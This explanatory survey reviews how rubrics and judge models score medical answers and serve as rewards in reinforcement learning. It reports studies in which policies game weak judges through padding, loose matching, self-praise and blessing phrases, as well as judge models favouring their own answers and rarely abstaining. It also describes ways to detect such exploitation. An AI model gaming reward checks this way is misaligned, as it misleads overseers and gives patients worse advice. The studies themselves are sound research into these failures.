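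*Position: Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes* (2026) compares 1,135 criteria from HealthBench Professional with medical guidelines. After setting aside 150 criteria that weren't clinical, such as those on formatting, it reports that a guideline supported 881 of the remaining 985, or 89 percent. The relevant guideline did not address 67 criteria and contradicted 28. For the other nine, the guideline noted a lack of evidence or consensus.

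A language model made most of these comparisons. After allowing for its errors, the paper claims that 86 percent of the clinical criteria are supported. A criterion that contradicts a guideline is not always a mistake, since a specialist may have good reasons to depart from the guideline or may know of newer evidence. Still, someone can check a criterion against a guideline once and correct it for all future answers, which is impossible with a physician's unexplained preference for one answer over another.

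Lawyers have fewer ready-made standards to check a rubric against. LEGIT takes its criteria from court judgments, but a lawyer who writes a rubric for an undecided question has to do the legal research first. If the lawyer expects answers to cite *Bragg*, they can read the decision and deduct points from answers that attribute the company's announcement to the court. But a model may cite a different case, and a rubric can't list every misreading of every case. The lawyer would still need a general criterion, such as "describes each cited decision correctly", and someone would have to read the decisions to apply it.

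### Telling graders to reject plausible errors

Instructions can at least rule out credit for plausibility. Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) gave ten physicians such a rule in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*. Their benchmark, MedQADE, has 3,800 questions from flashcards that German medical students use. Each question is a sentence with one gap, which five models filled with a word or short term. The physicians had to mark an answer wrong if it sounded plausible but was technically incorrect. They also had to mark answers wrong if they were vague or lacked a necessary specification. By this standard, B fails because of its dose, however useful its advice on allergies.

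On the 200 questions that all ten physicians graded, pairs of physicians gave the same verdict 84.1 percent of the time, with an average kappa of 0.612. This is much better than the agreement on HealthBench's shared criteria, but the rule about plausible errors may have had little to do with it, since the answers were very short and the physicians could see a reference answer from the flashcard. Philipp and colleagues had no group that graded without the rule, so its effect is unknown. Such a rule also can't help a grader who doesn't recognise the error.

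Nine judge models received the same criteria and reference answers. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, agreed with the physicians' majority verdict with a kappa of 0.694, while the average physician agreed with the majority of the other nine physicians at 0.709. So on short answers with a reference, a good judge model agrees with the majority nearly as well as an individual physician does.

The judge models, however, were less cautious than the physicians. Graders could abstain if they lacked the expertise to give a verdict, and physicians did so more often as the questions got harder. The typical physician abstained on 2.7 percent of the answers to the easiest questions and 13.7 percent of the answers to the hardest. Seven of the nine judge models abstained on at most 0.51 percent overall, and the two that agreed best with the physicians never abstained. The models' lower rates may be partly justified,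 because a model can correctly answer a question that a physician outside the specialty can't. But a judge model that never abstains doesn't help a developer identify doubtful cases to send to a physician.

Most of the judge models also favoured their own answers. Philipp and colleagues compared each model's verdicts on its own answers with those of models from other families on the same answers. Four of the five models that had both written and graded answers marked their own as correct more often than the other models did, by 8 to 16 percentage points. The fifth did so less often, by about 4 points. A judge model that has learned the same wrong dose as the model that wrote the answer will miss the error unless the rubric states the right dose.

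## Training on rubric scores

When developers use a rubric only to evaluate a finished model, a judge model's mistakes make the score less accurate. If the score is also the training reward, the policy learns to produce more of the answers that the judge scores too highly.

### From criteria to a reward

Gunjal and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, trained a language model on rubric scores in medicine and science. For each of about 20,000 medical questions, GPT-4o read a reference answer and wrote a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria. A judge model, GPT-4o mini, then decided whether each new answer met each criterion. If *c* is 1 for a criterion the answer meets and 0 for one it doesn't, and *w* is the criterion's weight, the reward for answer *y* to question *x* is

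$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

GPT-4o labelled each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall (a mistake to avoid), and the researchers weighted these labels 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. They worded pitfalls positively, as in "The response avoids misinformation", so an answer earns the 0.9 by avoiding the mistake.

In the running example, suppose the rubric treats naming a suitable drug and telling the doctor to check kidney function as essential, the length of treatment and the signs that the patient needs a hospital as important, and side effects and the allergy alternative as optional. Answer A then earns 2.0 of 4.0 points, or 50 percent, and answer B earns 2.3, or 58 percent. Adding the pitfall "avoids recommending the ordinary dose" reverses the order, with 59 percent for A and 47 percent for B. But if the judge model wrongly marks B as avoiding the pitfall,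 B gets 65 percent and again scores higher than A.

The study used group relative policy optimization (GRPO) for training. The model being trained writes several answers to the same question, 16 in this study, and the judge model scores them all. GRPO subtracts the group's average from each score and divides the difference by the group's spread. The result, called the advantage, is positive for better-than-average answers and negative for worse ones. Training makes the answers with a positive advantage more likely. The judge model's scores replace the reward model that other developers train on preferences.

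Gunjal and colleagues also tried a version without fixed weights. The judge model read the whole rubric, including the labels, and gave the answer one overall score from 1 to 10. This version worked best, although a developer can't see how the judge model weighed the criteria. On HealthBench, models trained this way scored up to 31 percent higher, in relative terms, than models trained on a judge model's overall score without a rubric.

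A smaller experiment used 3,500 HealthBench questions for training and 1,000 others for testing. In every row of the table, the judge model gave one overall score, but the material guiding it differed from row to row.

| What the judge model saw besides the answer | HealthBench score after training |
|---|---|
| Only the question | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
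| A rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |
| A rubric written by a model from a reference answer | 35.9% |

The physicians' rubrics did about as well as rubrics a model wrote from reference answers. Generic criteria applied to every question, such as whether the answer contains correct information, did worse than criteria written for each question.

These gains may be overstated, because GPT-4o mini both supplied the rewards and scored the trained models. A model that had learned to exploit GPT-4o mini's mistakes would also have scored well on the test. The experiment didn't include a reward model trained on physicians' choices, so it can't show whether training on rubrics works better than training on preferences.

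### Credit the answer did not earn

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested whether such gains hold up when other judge models score the answers. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical questions, once with rewards from GPT-4o mini and once with rewards from GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger judge. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) scored the same answers with the same rubrics but did not influence training. Before training, GPT-4o mini agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9 percent of the medical criteria, and GPT-OSS-120B on 92.1 percent.

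Every 25 training steps, the researchers identified the criteria that the training judge had begun to credit since the previous check. They calculated what share of these criteria, by weight, all three panel members rejected. With GPT-4o mini, the share rose from 39 to 65 percent. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15 and 21 percent. These figures cover only newly credited criteria, so they don't mean that 65 percent of all the points were false.

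A likely reason for the rise is that real improvements become harder to find as the policy learns, while wording that wins false credit keeps working. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, the share also rose by about 25 percentage points for larger policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

The researchers used GPT-4.1 to score both policies on HealthBench. The policy trained with GPT-4o mini as the judge improved from 21.4 to 29.3 percent by step 200, then fell to 27.7 percent by step 450, although its training reward kept rising. The policy trained with the stronger judge finished at 31.6 percent.

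The panel can also be wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the judge models with medical experts on a separate set of answers. The panel members had macro F1 scores between 79.7 and 80.9, while GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2 and GPT-4o mini 76.3. Since GPT-OSS-120B matched the experts about as well as the panel members did, some of the 15 to 21 percent may be the panel's mistakes. Panel mistakes are a less convincing explanation for the rise under GPT-4o mini, because the panel stayed the same throughout.

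The researchers sorted 53,447 cases of false credit in medicine and science into three kinds. The table adds invented medical examples.

| Kind of false credit | Share | The criterion requires | The judge model accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only part of the criterion is met | 36.0% | Naming the side effects and saying when to stop the drug | A list of side effects |
| The content is implied but not stated | 34.6% | Telling the doctor to check kidney function before prescribing | "The dose depends on kidney function" |
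| The match is too loose | 29.4% | Giving the reduced dose for this patient | Any dose of the right drug |

The stronger judge gave about one-seventh as much false credit, but in nearly the same proportions. Loose matching could give B credit for its wrong dose, especially if the criterion doesn't state the correct dose.

Judge models can give credit for content that is missing from an answer. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) describes a patient who asks how often to attend check-ups after receiving a stent, and whether the schedule varies by region. The rubric requires the answer to include a question about where the patient lives. One answer included only a statement that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge model marked the criterion as met.

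Fan and Yoon tested whether AI judges still give credit when the required content is missing. They took 1,000 answers that had earned credit during training and used GPT-5.5 to remove everything that a particular criterion required, leaving the generic statements. GPT-4o mini still credited 82.0 percent of the criteria it had credited before, and the newer GPT-5.4 mini credited 69.8 percent. When GPT-5.5 instead removed only generic statements, the judges still credited 93.1 and 95.0 percent, respectively. Removing the required content therefore reduced credit more, but most of the credit didn't depend on that content. The judges might do better on ordinary answers, since training may already have favoured wording in these answers that earns credit without the content.

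One false credit can cause training to make an answer more likely when it should make it less likely. Suppose three answers in a group deserve a reward of 0.6 and a fourth deserves 0.5. The fourth is below the group's average of 0.575, so training should make it less likely. If false credit raises its reward to 0.7, the average becomes 0.625 and training makes the fourth answer more likely.

Fan and Yoon's remedy is to have the judge model give three scores for each criterion: whether the answer meets it, whether the required content is present, and whether evidence supports it. Only the lowest score counts. Their method also rewords unclear criteria during training and gives more weight to the types of criteria the policy often misses.

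With the full method, Qwen3-4B scored 13.0 on the accuracy criteria of HealthBench Hard, compared with 10.6 after ordinary GRPO and 8.8 before training. Another baseline, a modified version of GRPO, scored 13.3. Each configuration was trained only once, so differences this small could be due to chance. The check for missing content wouldn't catch the error in B, because B gives a dose.

### Faults that no criterion mentions

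A judge model that applies every criterion correctly can still reward a worse answer if the rubric omits that answer's flaws. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this by having the panel compare answers from the medical policy trained with the stronger judge with those from the same model before training. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4 percent when it did not. The table gives the panel's average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

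| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Criteria that rewarded answers for including certain content carried 90.2 percent of the rubrics' weight, while criteria that required the judge to check whether the answer was true carried 3.6 percent. During training, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The policy met more of the criteria for including content, but slightly fewer of those for avoiding faults.

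Part of the fall in factual correctness comes from the rating scale, which counts errors per answer. An answer with one or two minor errors gets a 5, and one with three or four errors gets a 3. A longer answer can therefore get a lower rating even if its claims are no less reliable. As the policy met more of the criteria for including content, the share of its claims that were incorrect hardly changed, but its answers contained more incorrect claims, so a patient would still read more false statements.

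The comparison without a rubric wasn't neutral either, because the judges had instructions to rate an answer with many items and several errors below a shorter, fully accurate one. This standard is sensible for medical advice, but it probably increased the preference for the untrained model's shorter answers. The preference was weaker on HealthBench's questions, where the panel's majority chose the untrained model in 57 percent of pairs, excluding ties. Factual correctness still fell there, from 4.78 to 4.36.

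### How easy points offset a missed decision

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes much of this decline to the weighted sum. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and scored it on two measures from HealthBench. Rubric coverage is the score on criteria written for each conversation. Appropriateness is the score on the physicians' shared criteria, such as whether an answer clearly tells the patient to seek emergency care. Neither set of criteria was in the training data.

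After training on a weighted sum, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The average answer grew from about 3,000 to 11,700 characters. In response to "My baby has a fever", the trained policy wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was that the answer should not bury the referral in a long text.

In a weighted sum, points for one criterion can replace points for any other. Suppose a rubric has 30 equally weighted criteria, and one is to send the patient to a hospital immediately. An answer that leaves out that advice loses 3.3 percent of the points, but it can more than make up the loss by mentioning rest and fluids, which are much easier to get right than the decision about the hospital.

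The researchers found this incentive before any training by editing the model's answers to 300 medical cases and measuring how the reward changed. Naming one more item from the rubric, without discussing it, raised the reward by 7.3 points on a 100-point scale. Removing the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless rewording changed it. Adding an unnecessary high-risk test hardly affected the reward because the rubric had no criterion against it.

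Their alternative, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups, such as ruling out emergencies, choosing tests and deciding where to send the patient. An answer earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group. If *q* is 1 for a criterion the answer meets, or for a listed mistake it avoids, and 0 otherwise, the reward is

$$R = \frac{\sum_k W_k \prod_{i \in G_k} q_i}{\sum_k W_k}, \qquad W_k = \sum_{i \in G_k} |w_i|$$

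Here *G* is a group of criteria and *W* is their combined weight. One unmet criterion makes the group's product zero. Meeting a criterion therefore adds nothing to the score unless all the others in the group are already met, in which case it adds the group's whole weight.

For example, the 33-point version of the running rubric awards 8 points for the correct reduced dose. Without the rubric's penalty for the ordinary dose, a weighted sum gives A 18 points and B 16. The items can instead be scored in groups. The drug, the kidney function check and the dose form one group worth 18 points, length of treatment, side effects and the allergy alternative form another worth 10, and the hospital signs stand alone. A then keeps its 18 points, or 55 percent, while B falls to 10, or 30 percent.

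Grouping can also be too strict. Answer C gives the right dose but, like B, omits the reminder to check kidney function. It would earn 24 points under the sum but only 10 with grouping, the same as B, which gives a dangerous dose.

In ProRubric, the judge model gives one verdict per group instead of separate verdicts that are multiplied together. DeepSeek-V4-Pro first rewrites each group as a short description of what a good answer achieves, ending with a condition that fails the whole group, such as delaying urgent care. The table compares this method with several others. Results are averages over three training runs, except for the untrained model.

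| Reward | Rubric coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, more weight on critical criteria | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Weighted sum, shorter length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Weighted sum plus one criterion for appropriateness | 33.7 | 34.2 |
| Original criteria in groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One overall score from the same criteria | 34.9 | 36.7 |
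| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Training on a weighted sum lowered appropriateness by 28.1 points. ProRubric recovers 10.8 of those points, which leaves it 17.3 below the untrained model, and it has the highest coverage. It still adds the groups' points together, so a policy can offset failure in one group with success in another. Its answers still averaged about 9,800 characters.

The single overall score that Gunjal and colleagues had already tried did as well as grouping, so the benefit seems to come from no longer scoring each criterion separately and adding up the points. Tripling the weight of critical criteria didn't help, probably because many easy points remained.

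Mahmoud and colleagues had instead attributed the decline to faults that the rubrics don't cover, and this study also supports that explanation. Adding one criterion, which requires the answer to stay on the question and suit the person asking, raised appropriateness by 8.2 points under the ordinary weighted sum. Grouping the original criteria raised it by 8.9 points. With both ProRubric and the extra criterion, appropriateness reached 43.1. Missing criteria and the weighted sum therefore each seem to explain part of the decline.

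Adding a KL penalty preserved more appropriateness but prevented most of the learning. With the largest penalty tested, the weighted sum produced scores of 49.3 for appropriateness and 28.4 for coverage, both close to the untrained model's. Training the model to imitate the answer with the highest rubric score among six samples worked better. Appropriateness rose to 66.3 and HealthBench coverage to 35.1, although accuracy on medical exam questions fell from 65.2 to 59.5 percent. Rubrics may therefore be safer for selecting training examples than as a reward to optimize.

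Judge models, not clinicians, scored all the trained models' answers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which produced the figures in the table, matched physicians' verdicts with a balanced F1 of 0.62, compared with 0.65 for the average physician. The size of the decline depends heavily on the judge. Appropriateness fell by 28.1 points when scored by DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but by only 8.2 when scored by Doubao-lite, which is from the same family as the training judge. Judges that compared answers without a rubric also rated the model trained on the weighted sum worse than the untrained model. Excluding ties and inconsistent verdicts, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the untrained model's answer in 66 percent of pairs and GPT-5.6-luna in 94 percent. The two judges gave opposite results for ProRubric, where DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the untrained model's answer in 33 percent of pairs and GPT-5.6-luna in 80 percent.

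Most of the shared criteria concern what an answer should do, so the fall to 26.0 shows that the policy got worse at deciding this, but not that it gave more wrong doses.

*Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (Lan, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes training a policy on one type of criterion at a time instead of combining them all. A policy might spend one stage on completeness, the next on accuracy, and later ones on following instructions, using context and communicating well. On held-out HealthBench questions, Qwen3-4B scored 0.716 with this method and 0.690 with a weighted sum of the criteria, while Qwen3-14B scored 0.788 and 0.762. During the accuracy stage, a policy can't offset a wrong dose with advice on allergies. But without a second measure, such as appropriateness, the higher scores can't show whether the answers improved in ways the rubrics don't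 cover.

### Detecting exploitation during training

A developer who sees only the training reward may not notice when a policy starts to exploit the judge model. A panel of stronger models can check the answers, but it is expensive to run. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, the self-internalization gap. The policy first writes answers with the rubric in its prompt. The researchers then measure how much the probability it assigns to those answers drops when the prompt contains only the question. If the gap shrinks, the policy has learned to write answers that fit the rubric without being given it.

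This signal closely followed the panel's scores, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97 in the four main training runs. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, the gap stopped shrinking midway through training, near the point where the panel's scores peaked, so a developer could have stopped there even though the training reward kept rising. However, the signal can't reveal faults that the rubric leaves out. With the stronger judge, the gap kept shrinking until the end, even though the panel judged the final medical answers less factually correct than the untrained model's.

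Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately trained a model to exploit its reward so that they would know when the exploitation began. They trained Qwen3-4B on rubric scores and added a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer had a particular feature, such as praising itself or using certain words, so they could track the ordinary rubric score and the bonus separately. The model scored 42.8 on HealthBench before training, 47.4 after training without a bonus, and 36.1 after training with the bonus for self-praise.

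On HealthBench, the policy began exploiting phrases that bless the user around step 68, certain words around step 91 and self-praise around step 460. The features it exploited sooner were also more common in good answers early in training, relative to bad ones. If this pattern holds more widely, headings and extra advice would be easy for a policy to exploit, because they often appear in good medical answers.

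Wang and colleagues also built an agent that looks for exploitation in training records. It receives the questions, answers, total scores and rubrics, but not the separate bonus. It compares early answers with later ones, proposes a feature that may be earning unjustified reward, and searches for the step where that feature became common. For the three HealthBench runs, its best version placed that step at 75, 86 and 454, all within seven steps of the reference points. Simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed the exploitation in three of the six runs across both tasks.

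Every run in this comparison contained exploitation, so the comparison doesn't measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm. The features were also visible in the text. A model's habit of praising its own answers is easy to spot across thousands of them, but wrong doses look much like correct ones. To find the wrong doses, the agent would need medical knowledge or a reference book as well as the training records.

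### What changes when a rubric replaces preferences

Training on rubric scores can remove errors that a preference does not reveal, such as B's wrong dose or the missing danger signs, if the rubric's author foresaw them. Headings and a confident tone raise the score only if a criterion rewards them, but criteria for style and communication carried 11.3 percent of the weight in the rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues analysed.

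The judge model still has to apply the criteria correctly. On the 33-point rubric, including its penalty for the ordinary dose, A gets 18 points. B gets 8 if the judge model detects the wrong dose and 24 if it misses the error on both dose criteria. B's average reward is therefore higher than A's if the judge model detects the error less than 37.5 percent of the time. That threshold is close to the 31 percent for human graders in the earlier preference example. The judge model's task is easier, though, because the rubric gives the correct dose.

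Other errors move from the grader to the rubric's author, who may omit a criterion, state the wrong dose or give too many points for easy additions. In much of this research, a language model writes the rubric, so the rubric includes a physician's knowledge only if the reference answers contain it. Mistakes in a rubric are still easier to correct than a physician's unexplained choice.

None of these studies compared rubric rewards with a reward model trained on physicians' or lawyers' preferences, and none trained on legal rubrics. They also trained small models. Mahmoud and colleagues tested models of up to 32 billion parameters and found that false credit grows under a weak judge, but they trained each configuration only once. ProRubric used models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and MetaRubric used models of similar size or smaller. A larger model may produce more correct doses and gain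 less from padding its answers, but it may also be better at finding wording that the judge model wrongly accepts.
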